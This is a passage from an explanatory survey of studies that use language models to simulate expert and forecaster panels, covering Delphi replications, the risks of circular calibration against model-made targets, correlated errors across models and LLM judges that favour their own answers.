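| Inflation, current year | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Inflation, next year | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
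| Growth, next year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Growth, in two years | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Unemployment, long term | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The two panels were about equally accurate. Their errors were identical to two decimal places in half of the 16 combinations of variable and period. GPT-4o might have reproduced some of the outcomes up to 2023 from its training data, but it was also competitive in the six rounds of 2024 and 2025, after that data ended. It did better than the real panel on unemployment in the current year (an error of 0.05 against 0.15) and worse on inflation (0.10 against 0.01). With so few rounds, these differences could easily be due to chance.

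The simulated forecasters' predictions varied much less than the real ones', with about 4% to 26% as much variation, depending on the variable and the period. Real forecasters disagreed most about unemployment in the long term, on which the simulated ones were almost unanimous.

The choice of personas may have contributed to this. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only neutral descriptions, using a model to reject any that expressed an opinion. One excluded persona was an economist optimistic about US growth, and another was sceptical of central banks. The remaining personas mostly described research interests, which give a forecaster little reason to expect higher inflation than a colleague. The shared data and previous medians then drew them all towards the same numbers.

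### Did the personas help?

Iadisernia and Camassa ran the same prompt 100 times per round without a persona, a control that many studies lack, and compared the errors. The average difference was 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They recommend leaving out the personas to save computing costs.

Anne Hansen and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion when they simulated the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. According to Iadisernia and Camassa, Hansen's team collected the education, employers and professional roles of the survey's real participants by hand and built personas from them. Accuracy fell measurably when the team replaced these personas with a generic forecaster.

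Several differences between the studies could explain their disagreement. Hansen and colleagues based their personas on members of the panel they were simulating, while the PersonaHub descriptions had no connection to the ECB's forecasters. The countries and the other information in the prompts also differed. No one has tried both kinds of persona with the same model and survey, so the disagreement is unresolved.

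Graham and colleagues note that, even with detailed personas, the simulated forecasts were still visibly more concentrated than the human ones in most of the quarters and variables that Hansen and colleagues report. The American survey publishes its answers anonymously, so Hansen and colleagues could not give each simulated forecaster the real person's earlier forecasts, a step that had helped greatly with the CFOs.

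### Forecasting well and answering like a forecaster

Both persona tests measured accuracy, meaning how close the forecasts came to what later happened in the economy. A simulated panel needs fidelity, meaning how close its answers come to those of the real panel. If $s$ is the simulated forecast, $h$ the human one and $y$ the outcome, then

$$s - y = (s - h) + (h - y).$$

The left side is the simulation's forecasting error. The first term on the right is the difference between the simulation and the panel, and the second is the panel's own error. Suppose forecasters expect inflation of 2% and it turns out to be 5%. A simulated panel that predicts 2.1% has forecast badly but reproduced the forecasters' view almost exactly. A simulated panel that predicts 4.5% is much more useful to an investor but much less useful to someone studying what forecasters believed.

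Two panels can be equally accurate and still give different answers. Both panels in the ECB study had a typical error of 0.5 points for growth in the following year. Two forecasts that are each off by 0.5 points are identical if they err in the same direction, but a full point apart if they err in opposite directions.

Some of Iadisernia and Camassa's results suggest that the medians were often the same. For long-term core inflation, which excludes food and energy, the two panels' errors tied in 94% of cases. But long-term forecasts usually stay near the ECB's 2% target, and the prompt included the previous round's medians. A program that repeated those medians might have matched the new ones just as often. The rounds in which the forecasters changed their minds would be a better test.

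The personas could also affect fidelity without affecting accuracy. If they made one forecaster too pessimistic and another too optimistic, the median could stay the same while the panel became more realistic. Iadisernia and Camassa do not report the spread of the forecasts without personas, so their control cannot rule out a small effect of this kind.

Knowledge of later events makes a simulated forecaster more accurate, but it makes the simulation less faithful if the real forecasters were taken by surprise. In early 2020, the simulated CFOs were wrong about the economy, as a faithful simulation should have been, because the real CFOs were wrong too. Graham and colleagues designed their study around the distinction between accuracy and faithfulness, and judged GPT-5.4 only by what the CFOs had said. Similarly, GPT-5's perfect record in the car accident case measures how well it applied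 the law. A model meant to stand in for the 61 judges would have had to depart from the law in about half of its decisions, and in the same versions of the case as the judges did.

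## Simulated Delphi panels of security and ice-sheet experts

Experts who estimate risks often exchange arguments, unlike the simulated forecasters in the European Central Bank study. They usually use some version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers, sometimes over several rounds. The anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to dominate.

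Researchers choose Delphi panelists for their expertise, not to represent a profession. They want the best available estimate of something nobody can measure directly, such as the chance of an accident at a new type of reactor. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three or four months, and that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could take over the entire procedure, including the facilitator's job.

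### Five personas and a mediator

For questions about computer security, the simulated panel consisted of a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona read the human experts' briefing and gave an estimate with a written rationale. The model, now acting as mediator, summarised the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values without saying who had made them. The personas then revised or confirmed their answers. In symbols, persona $j$'s estimate in round $r$ is

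$$\hat q_j^{(r)} = \mathcal{M}\big(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the language model, $Q$ the question, $E$ the evidence, $\pi_j$ the persona and $F^{(r-1)}$ the mediator's feedback from the previous round, which is empty at the start. Apart from random variation and their own earlier answers, the members of a panel differ only in $\pi_j$.

Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since surpassed, to repeat studies originally done with human experts. Each repetition took 5 to 24 minutes and cost $2 to $76.

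### Two human panels that disagreed

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these studies, a two-hour online workshop. Security experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed at one step of a cyberattack with help from an AI model. They were told that the chance without AI was 25%, and they gave estimates for five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest test problem the model could solve. The workshop used a variant of Delphi in which experts discuss their first estimates and then make second ones, and researchers combine only the second (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

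The organisers split the experts into two groups, which received the same materials but held separate discussions. The table shows the average of the individual final estimates in each group.

| AI ability | Panel A | Panel B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| Second | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| Third | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| Fourth | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| Highest | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

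The average gap between the panels is 16.6 percentage points. Panel A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solved hard test problems would help them greatly. Panel B thought such problems are neat and isolated while real attacks are messy, so success on the tests meant little. By the last question, panel A's final answers were 70%, 70% and 75%, and both remaining members of panel B said 38%, so anyone who saw only one panel would have thought the experts largely agreed.

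GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from panel A by an average of 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Nobody can observe the true chance of success, so these differences can't be read as errors. Researchers can, however, observe how much the answer changes when they ask other experts. The two human panels were both qualified and had the same briefing, so the 16.6-point difference between them shows how much the result depended on which experts were chosen. If a simulated panel is closer to panel A than panel B is, its distance from panel A is no reason to trust it less than a second group of experts.

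The gap between the two panels is the right yardstick, but here it is based on few experts and is easy to satisfy. Panel A had four members and panel B three, falling to three and two for the last three questions, so another pair of groups could easily have differed by 8 points or 25. The result also depends on which panel serves as the reference. The panels differed by 16.6 points on average, and GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from panel A, so its average distance from panel B must be between 11.6 and 21.6 points. Opus 4.1 generally estimated higher risks than panel A, whose estimates were higher than panel B's on every question. If Opus was higher than panel A on all five, it was about 29 points from panel B on average.

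A very simple rule would also have passed. Someone who knew only that the AI ability increased from question to question might have guessed 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, which is about 9 points from each human panel. When experts disagree this much, staying within their disagreement is a minimum requirement and only weak evidence of good reasoning.

### A question that most personas read the same way

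The second security study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), had nine experts estimate ten quantities for one type of attack. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round, which shows why researchers would like to automate the work. Fritz also co-authored this study.

Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. The briefing assumed that ten criminal groups would carry out such attacks without AI. With the most capable AI, the median estimate was 30 groups among the human experts, 27 in GPT-5.1's panel and 175 in Opus 4.1's.

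Murray and colleagues had also run a simulated panel, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its counts and money amounts were often lower, by up to 70%. Lorenz and Fritz adapted their personas from this panel. Two models from the same company, playing similar experts, deviated from the human estimates in opposite directions, although differences in the prompts may have contributed.

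One question asked for the average payment that criminals receive after a successful attack. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, and the human experts answered it that way. In each simulated panel, however, four of the five personas started from the average over all victims, $165,000 (0.30 × $550,000). Their reading was defensible because the question literally asked about all successful attacks, but it gave them a starting point 70% below the intended one. This may also explain some of the low amounts in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 panel, though nobody has confirmed it.

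In both panels, only the defensive security specialist read the question as intended. After the mediator of the Opus panel reported estimates from $170,000 to $575,000 with a mean of $254,000, this persona cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 in the second round, explaining that it had been an outlier and should moderate its view. This brought it closer to the majority, who had misread the question. The same persona on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of the payment with the chance of receiving one.

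Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. A researcher can reword a question and rerun a simulated panel in minutes, whereas a human panel might be impossible to reconvene. But Lorenz and Fritz knew where to look because they had human answers that differed from the models'.

Human experts misread questions too. In the workshop with panels A and B, the organisers removed the answers of two of the nine experts who attended, after confirming in follow-up conversations that the two had misunderstood. The other seven experts' answers still gave a usable result. In the simulated panels, four of five members on both models made the same misreading, so checking answers against the majority or a second model would not have revealed it.

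### Personas differ less than models

Lorenz and Fritz used their repetition of the nine-expert study to compare two sources of variety.

| Comparison | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| The same persona on different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

In the first round, changing the model moved an estimate twice as much as changing the expert it was playing. A panel with five job titles can look diverse even when its answers depend mostly on what all five have in common. Some of the 2.4 points may also be random variation between runs. In another test using the workshop questions, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security experts with five identical "superforecasters", generalists known for accurate predictions. The panel's average changed by only 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points with Opus 4.1.

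After mediation, the difference between personas had nearly disappeared, but the difference between models had hardly changed. Each panel received a summary of only its own members' views, so GPT-5.1's personas never saw what Opus 4.1's had said. The result therefore doesn't show that differences between models are harder to resolve than differences between personas. Panels A and B didn't see each other's views either, and a large gap remained between them after their discussions. A fairer test of whether models can persuade each other would put both in one panel.

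The figures show that agreement within a simulated panel is a poor measure of certainty. As in the conjoint experiments, a confidence interval from a single model leaves out the differences between models. Mediation narrows the interval further by drawing the personas' answers together, even though it adds no new evidence.

Human experts also move towards each other, but they start and end further apart. On the measure Lorenz and Fritz used, the human panel's spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between the rounds, Opus 4.1's from 0.49 to 0.19 and GPT-5.1's from 0.10 to 0.08. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by disagreement between models, not by the final spread. This is sensible, but the models already agreed in the first round on the misread question and on one of the ice-sheet estimates.

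### Half the human estimate for 2050

The ice-sheet study tested the method on a very different subject. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) turned to experts because sea levels are hard to project with the usual computer models, especially the upper end of the range. The 22 experts estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under low and high warming. For each quantity, they gave a middle estimate and two limits, with a 5% chance of the true value falling below the lower limit and a 5% chance of it exceeding the upper one.

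Lorenz and Fritz replaced the security personas with those of five ice and climate scientists, including a specialist in Greenland's glaciers and a computer modeler. They compared the simulated panels with the 14 human experts whose answers they could use. For 2050 under high warming, the human median was 120 mm, while both simulated panels estimated about 65 mm.

This large difference occurred at the study's shortest time span, although Lorenz and Fritz describe the simulated panels as generally close to the human ones over shorter periods. For 2300 under high warming, GPT-5.1's median was still near half the human median, while Opus 4.1's was much closer to it. The two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Like the human experts, both models gave wider ranges for later years and greater warming, and these ranges extended further toward high values than toward low ones.

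The human results had been public for years before the models' training ended, so contamination should have narrowed the gap. Either the models had not learned those results or their answers did not reflect them. The 65 mm figure may still turn out to be closer to the truth than 120 mm, because experts can also be wrong together. But a researcher who wanted to know what ice-sheet scientists believed would have been misled, and the agreement between two models from competing companies would have seemed to confirm the mistake. There was no second human panel to show whether a factor-of-two difference is unusual among such experts.

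Lorenz and Fritz also gave post-2018 observations of the ice sheets to GPT-5.1, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. The observations differed from the earlier trend by fractions of a millimetre, and their margins of error were larger than the differences. The experiment therefore shows that new evidence can change a simulated panel's estimates, but not that it changes them by the right amount.

### Checking estimates against known answers

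Organisers can test an expert panel with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* explains that the ice-sheet researchers used the results to give some experts more weight than others. Lorenz and Fritz ran a similar check on their simulated security experts.

The researchers took published results from three benchmarks that measure how often AI systems solve security problems. They hid one system's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results. GPT-5.1's estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.97, and Opus 4.1's at 0.93 to 0.98. Average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for always guessing the average of the other results.

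The highest correlations partly reflect easy distinctions between types of task. One benchmark contains three types, and guessing the average for each gives a correlation of 0.79. GPT-5.1 reached 0.97 over the whole benchmark, but its average correlation within a task type was only 0.71. The personas were also overconfident, since their stated ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

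Memorization does not explain the panels' accuracy. Two of the benchmarks appeared after the models' training data ended. For the third, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the success rates without showing them any other results, and the errors rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Opus 4.1. The panels needed to know which systems they were judging. When the researchers hid the names and descriptions, the correlations became negative on two benchmarks. A panel without that information can do little more than guess the average of the visible results, and that average is lower when the hidden result is higher.

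These checks support using simulated panels for factual estimates, since a panel that failed them would be hard to trust with anything more difficult. But they cover only part of the reasoning. The panels predicted how AI systems would perform on tests, while the risk studies were about what such performance would mean in a real attack. Panels A and B had disagreed about that step. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, also point out that disagreement between groups of experts makes the human baseline uncertain. They add a concern about circularity, because language models are estimating the dangers of language models.

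Seed questions cannot be used to check value weights. Suppose a simulated panel of physicians gives patient autonomy a weight of 30%. A researcher cannot look up the correct weight, and no later event will reveal it. A survey can measure how much weight real physicians give to autonomy, as the ValuePrism study did, but it requires the panel that the simulation was meant to replace. Physicians also may not value what they should. Good results on security benchmarks therefore do not support using a simulated Delphi panel to set ethical weights, which researchers have already tried.

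### One model beside six human experts

Jackson and colleagues recommend designs that combine automated estimates with human oversight. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) tested one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions as six senior experts. A human facilitator checked the model's sources, asked the experts to clarify unclear answers and decided where they agreed. The study had only one round, so nobody revised an estimate after seeing the others', and the model could not sway the experts.

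| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 conclusions from six published expert statements | Gemini fully agreed with 38 and partly with 2 |
| 20 questions about insomnia | Gemini was on the same side as most experts on 19 |
| 143 statements about endurance training | The human experts reached some form of consensus on 132 |
| 159 statements about strength and mixed training | Gemini diverged from the human experts on 4 |

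Speed and Metwally's discussion section gives a different figure for the first test, 84% of 32 conclusions. The published statements may also have been in Gemini's training data. The researchers told the model to use only sources from before each statement, but such instructions are unreliable. The insomnia questions came from one of the same statements, though the six experts who answered them were new.

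Gemini's one miss on insomnia concerned a newer class of sleeping pills. The experts gave mixed ratings and worried about the lack of long-term data, while Gemini fully endorsed the drugs because they work in the short term. As in the preventive care survey, the model did worst where professionals were divided, and such cases count for little in a score of 95%. Gemini explained its insomnia answers using published evidence and general principles. Unlike the experts, it never argued from practical experience, feasibility or how treatment should change over time.

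The consensus figures depend heavily on the facilitator. For strength training, 94 of the 159 statements reached only "conditional" consensus, which allowed experts to rate a statement differently if their explanations agreed on when the advice applied. One person made all these judgements and also classified Gemini's agreement with the panel. Google funded the study and employed both researchers.

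Even so, the design avoids the main weakness of a fully simulated panel. The consensus came from six people with separate careers, and the model added an opinion they could contradict. The design saves less money than full simulation, since the researchers still had to recruit and pay senior experts.

Speed and Metwally also put the strength training questions to eight less experienced practitioners who would normally have qualified for a Delphi panel. Only 65% of their answers were on the same side as the senior experts'. Gemini was much closer to the senior panel, though its figure was calculated differently. The researchers advise against including less experienced people when the goal is detailed guidance. A survey of how trainers work would have to include them, and a model that almost always agreed with the senior experts would represent them badly.

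## Using simulated professionals to set targets for language models

In the clearest published case of a simulated panel setting ethical weights, Khan and Prithula (2025), in *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, asked Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 how much protection the rules on generative AI in education should give to each of six things, from students to schools. No human panel took part, and the published prompt gave the models no profession or career. Each model scored every item from 5 to 10 and gave its reasons. As in other Delphi studies, it then received the other models' anonymous scores and reasons and could revise its own. Each item's final weight was the average of its revised scores.

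| What the rules should protect | First-round average | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| People, especially students and minors | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Epistemic integrity (truthful, reliable knowledge) | 9.17 | 9.50 |
| Society (trust, equity, sustainability) | 8.33 | 8.67 |
| Data | 7.67 | 8.00 |
| Educational processes | 6.67 | 7.00 |
| Institutions | 5.50 | 5.67 |

To measure agreement, Khan and Prithula used the intraclass correlation,

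$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

The three variances measure how much the scores differ between items, how much some raters score higher than others overall, and how much other disagreement remains. The ICC is close to 1 when nearly all the variation is between items. The ICC rose from 0.923 in the first round to 0.962 in the second, and Khan and Prithula treat anything above 0.90 as excellent.

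The real increase in the ICC was probably larger, because the first-round table seems to contain a mix-up. One model's reasons appear beside the wrong items. For example, its reason for the data score is about schools, and its reason for the institutions score is about teaching and assessment. Its second-round notes include starting scores that fit those reasons but not the table, such as 7 for institutions instead of 5. With these starting scores, the first-round ICC would be about 0.75. The second-round scores in the table give 0.989, not 0.962.

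One model also had a large influence on the apparent consensus. It kept all its first-round scores and cited the ICC of 0.92 in support of the ranking. The other two models moved towards its scores, and every final weight is within about a third of a point of its first answer.

### What agreement cannot show

A high ICC shows that the raters gave similar scores, but not that the scores reflect how much protection each item deserves. If all three models had reversed the scale, giving 5 instead of 10, 6 instead of 9 and so on, students would have received a final weight of 5 and institutions 9.33, but the ICC would have been the same.

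Khan and Prithula checked the models' understanding before the scoring. Each model had to restate the task, the items and the key terms in its own words, and all three passed. This check can catch a model that has misread the question, but not one that understands it and still weighs the answers as no teacher or parent would.

Khan and Prithula find it striking that truthful knowledge ranked almost level with students and that society ranked above data protection, which they say reverses a common instinct among regulators. Without a human panel, nobody can tell whether the models' rankings reflect something regulators missed or just a shared tendency to rank truthfulness highly.

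The researchers acknowledge that nobody can currently verify the weights, and that language models lack experience of real classrooms, may invent facts and may reproduce biases from their training data. They also concede that the models' judgements carry "weaker normative legitimacy" in formal regulation. They call for a human mediator to review every assessment. They recommend using the method for early scoping, after which human experts would validate or adjust the results.

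*LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar exercise in computer security. Cyber ranges are practice networks for security training, and a model weighted the criteria for judging them while playing four experts, including a security engineer and an operations manager. The researchers had no human panel either, and they call the weights "illustrative rather than definitive". They expect adding other roles, such as compliance auditors, to shift the weights.

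### How a shared error disappears

Khan and Prithula did not test a model against their weights. But if a regulator used the weights to score an educational chatbot, three language models would have set the standard for another language model. This would be circular calibration, which means setting a calibration target with answers from the same class of models that the target is meant to check.

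The problem is easiest to see in symbols. Let $h$ be the real panel's answer to some question, such as how much weight physicians give to patient autonomy. The simulated panel answers $h+s$, where $s$ is its error, and the model under test answers $h+m$. A researcher who has only the simulated panel measures

$$(h+m)-(h+s) = m-s,$$

while the true gap is $m$. The physicians' answer drops out of the calculation, so a model that makes exactly the same error as the simulated panel gets a perfect score.

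Suppose that, over many questions, both errors average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, with a correlation of $r$ between them. Then

$$E\big[(m-s)^2\big] = \sigma^2+\sigma^2-2r\sigma^2 = 2(1-r)\,\sigma^2.$$

The true expected squared gap is $\sigma^2$, so the measured one is $2(1-r)$ times as large.

| Correlation of errors | Measured squared gap ÷ true squared gap | Typical measured gap ÷ typical true gap |
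|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a simulated panel and a model are equally accurate, using the panel as the target makes the model look better than it is only when the correlation between their errors exceeds 0.5. Below that, the noise from the panel's errors makes the model look worse than it is. The threshold is lower if the panel is more accurate than the model. For instance, if the panel's typical error is half the model's, the threshold is 0.25.

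The formula leaves out errors that always go in the same direction. If the simulated panel and the tested model both underweight autonomy by 20 points on every question, those errors cancel completely, no matter how weakly their other errors correlate.

A target set by a simulated panel could hide much of the gap between a model and real professionals. Suppose physicians give autonomy a weight of 43.7%, a simulated panel gives it 12.8% and the model under test gives it 10%. The model is then 33.7 points below the physicians but only 2.8 points below the simulated panel. The first two weights come from the ValuePrism study of ethical dilemmas, which reports them for the pooled physicians and Sonar Pro.

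The autonomy weights of all 12 ValuePrism models allow a rough test of how often a simulated target would make a model look closer to physicians than it is. Having each model in turn set the target for the other 11 would give 132 comparisons. The typical (root mean square) gap between the tested model and the simulated target would be 11.6 points, compared with 28.4 between the tested model and the physicians. The tested model would look closer to the physicians than it is in 119 of the 132 comparisons.

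In the other 13 comparisons, the tested model is Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek Chat. These two models gave autonomy the most weight, so they were closest to the physicians on that value. A target set by a typical model would have penalised them for that weighting.

### Adjusting a model to a simulated target

The damage can grow when researchers use the target to change a model. If they move the model a fraction $a$ of the way towards the simulated panel, its true error becomes

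$$(1-a)\,m + a\,s.$$

A complete adjustment ($a = 1$) replaces the model's error with the panel's. In the example, the model's weight for autonomy rises from 10% to 12.8%. The measured gap falls to zero, but the true gap shrinks only from 33.7 points to 30.9.

Adjusting a model to match a simulated target would make it less accurate if it was already closer to the real professionals than the target was. Gemini 3 Pro gave autonomy 31.2%, which is 12.5 points below the physicians. Against the simulated target of 12.8%, it would appear 18.4 points too high. Adjusting it to the target would increase its true error from 12.5 points to 30.9, but the researchers would record this as an improvement.

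Repeated rounds could also remove disagreement. Suppose researchers repeatedly adjust a model to a simulated panel and use the adjusted model to simulate the next panel. If each round preserves a fraction $c$ of the spread, then a fraction $c^n$ of the original spread remains after $n$ rounds. The physicians' autonomy weights in ValuePrism had a standard deviation of 19 points. If each round preserved half of the spread, as the models roughly did in the preventive care survey, the standard deviation would be 9.5 points after one round and about 2.4 after three.

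This is only an illustration, since no one appears to have run such a sequence with simulated professionals. The loss might slow once little disagreement is left. It could also be faster, because a target with one average or majority answer per question, like the PSI-Delphi weights, contains no disagreement.

### What the target and the model can share

Using a different model for the panel may seem an obvious solution, but models can share errors in several ways.

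| What they share | Example | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | GPT-5.2 sets the target for GPT-5.2 | Use another model |
| The model family | GPT-5.2 sets the target for GPT-5.6 Sol | Use another company's model |
| Training data | Two companies train on many of the same texts | Collect human answers |
| Cases and value tags | A model writes the dilemmas and decides which values are at stake | Have professionals review them |
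| Judges | A model decides which answers count as good | Have professionals grade a sample |

A new version of a model may change little. In ValuePrism, GPT-5.2 gave autonomy 6.1% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave it 12.0%. If GPT-5.2 had set the target, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been 5.9 points from it and 31.7 points from the physicians.

In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised AI, language models wrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers. The study used judges from several companies to address circularity within one company's models, but it acknowledges that this does not address circularity across language models as a class. An all-model process could keep confirming its own results in ways that human evaluators would not.

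Cases and value tags can limit what a panel is able to express. If a model tags an option as neutral towards autonomy when physicians would say it violates autonomy, no choice in that case can count as concern for autonomy. Physicians corrected the tags in more than a third of the final ValuePrism cases. In the later blind retagging, physicians agreed with the existing tags 70% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other.

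GPT-5.2 ended up furthest from the physicians even though it wrote the ValuePrism cases. But physicians had screened its drafts, and in a fully simulated version of the study, the same kind of model would have both written and screened the cases.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

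Some of the overlap is hard to explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a direct relationship between the models. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If that trend has continued, replacing an old simulated panel with a newer one could improve the answers but make the remaining errors harder to detect.

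Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli compared them with the majority of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar models could not exceed about 2.6. On the same measure, human annotators reached between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions.

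All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models had voted independently with their usual accuracy of about 68%, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

The correlation is even higher for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions. Some correlation is inevitable in forecasting, because an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

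Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs of models that judged whether the same claims were true. They read each model's verdict from its written answer and, using two methods, from its internal activity. With one of these methods, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other method it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

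Their formula for this share explains why:

$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, then both accept 4% by chance alone. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. A less accurate partner from another family could easily cancel that gain.

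These correlations cannot be used directly in the formula for the calibration gap, because they come from questions with a correct or majority answer, and no one has measured the equivalent for professional value weights across many questions. They also fall on both sides of the threshold. A correlation of 0.26 would make the measured squared gap about 1.5 times the true one, while 0.77 would make it less than half the true one.

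For value weights, a shared direction of error may matter more than correlation. All 12 ValuePrism models gave autonomy less weight than the physicians did. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues compared models with an international expert panel on reporting standards and found a different shared tendency. The models ranked the items in roughly the right order but endorsed too many, so they did not reliably distinguish items the experts agreed on from contested ones.

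Simulated panels can also reach consensus too easily. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* repeated a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3. At every temperature tested, each model reached consensus on more of the 180 questions than the human experts had. A researcher who used consensus to judge whether a target was reliable would have trusted the simulated panels more than the human one.

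*AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* asked 11 models whether they agreed with 31 expert statements. It did not treat the models as 11 independent samples, because several share an architecture or training data.

### Finding shared errors without human answers

Even without knowing the right answers, researchers can detect some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. Using the test for contradictions, the researchers could prove that at least 11% were false.

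The test does not detect models that are consistently wrong. If both models answer that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is not smaller, their answers are as consistent as those of a correct pair. A simulated panel that always gives autonomy too little weight would also pass any consistency test. According to Gorbett and colleagues, other researchers have shown that an error shared by all evaluators cannot be identified from their scores alone.

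### Judges that prefer their own answers

A calibration target can also be a set of preferred answers instead of weights. Developers may have one model compare several answers and then train another model to produce answers like the winners. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how fairly models judge medical answers. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question in the role of "an expert US physician", without being told which model had written which.

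A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank that an answer got from its own model with the average rank that the same answer got from the other seven:

$$D = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from its own model}.$$

A positive value means that a model placed its own answer closer to the top than the other models did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models had positive values, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ansari and colleagues found a similar difference, 1.27 places, when they compared judges from an answer's own family with judges from other families. But the same-family judges included the model that wrote the answer, so this figure does not show how much models favour answers from other models in their family.

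The preference does not depend on recognising a name, since revealing which model had written each answer reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. It was about as strong when the judges had no scoring criteria, but only about half as strong when they ranked whole conversations with a simulated patient. The judges probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises related work in which judges also favoured models that function similarly to them.

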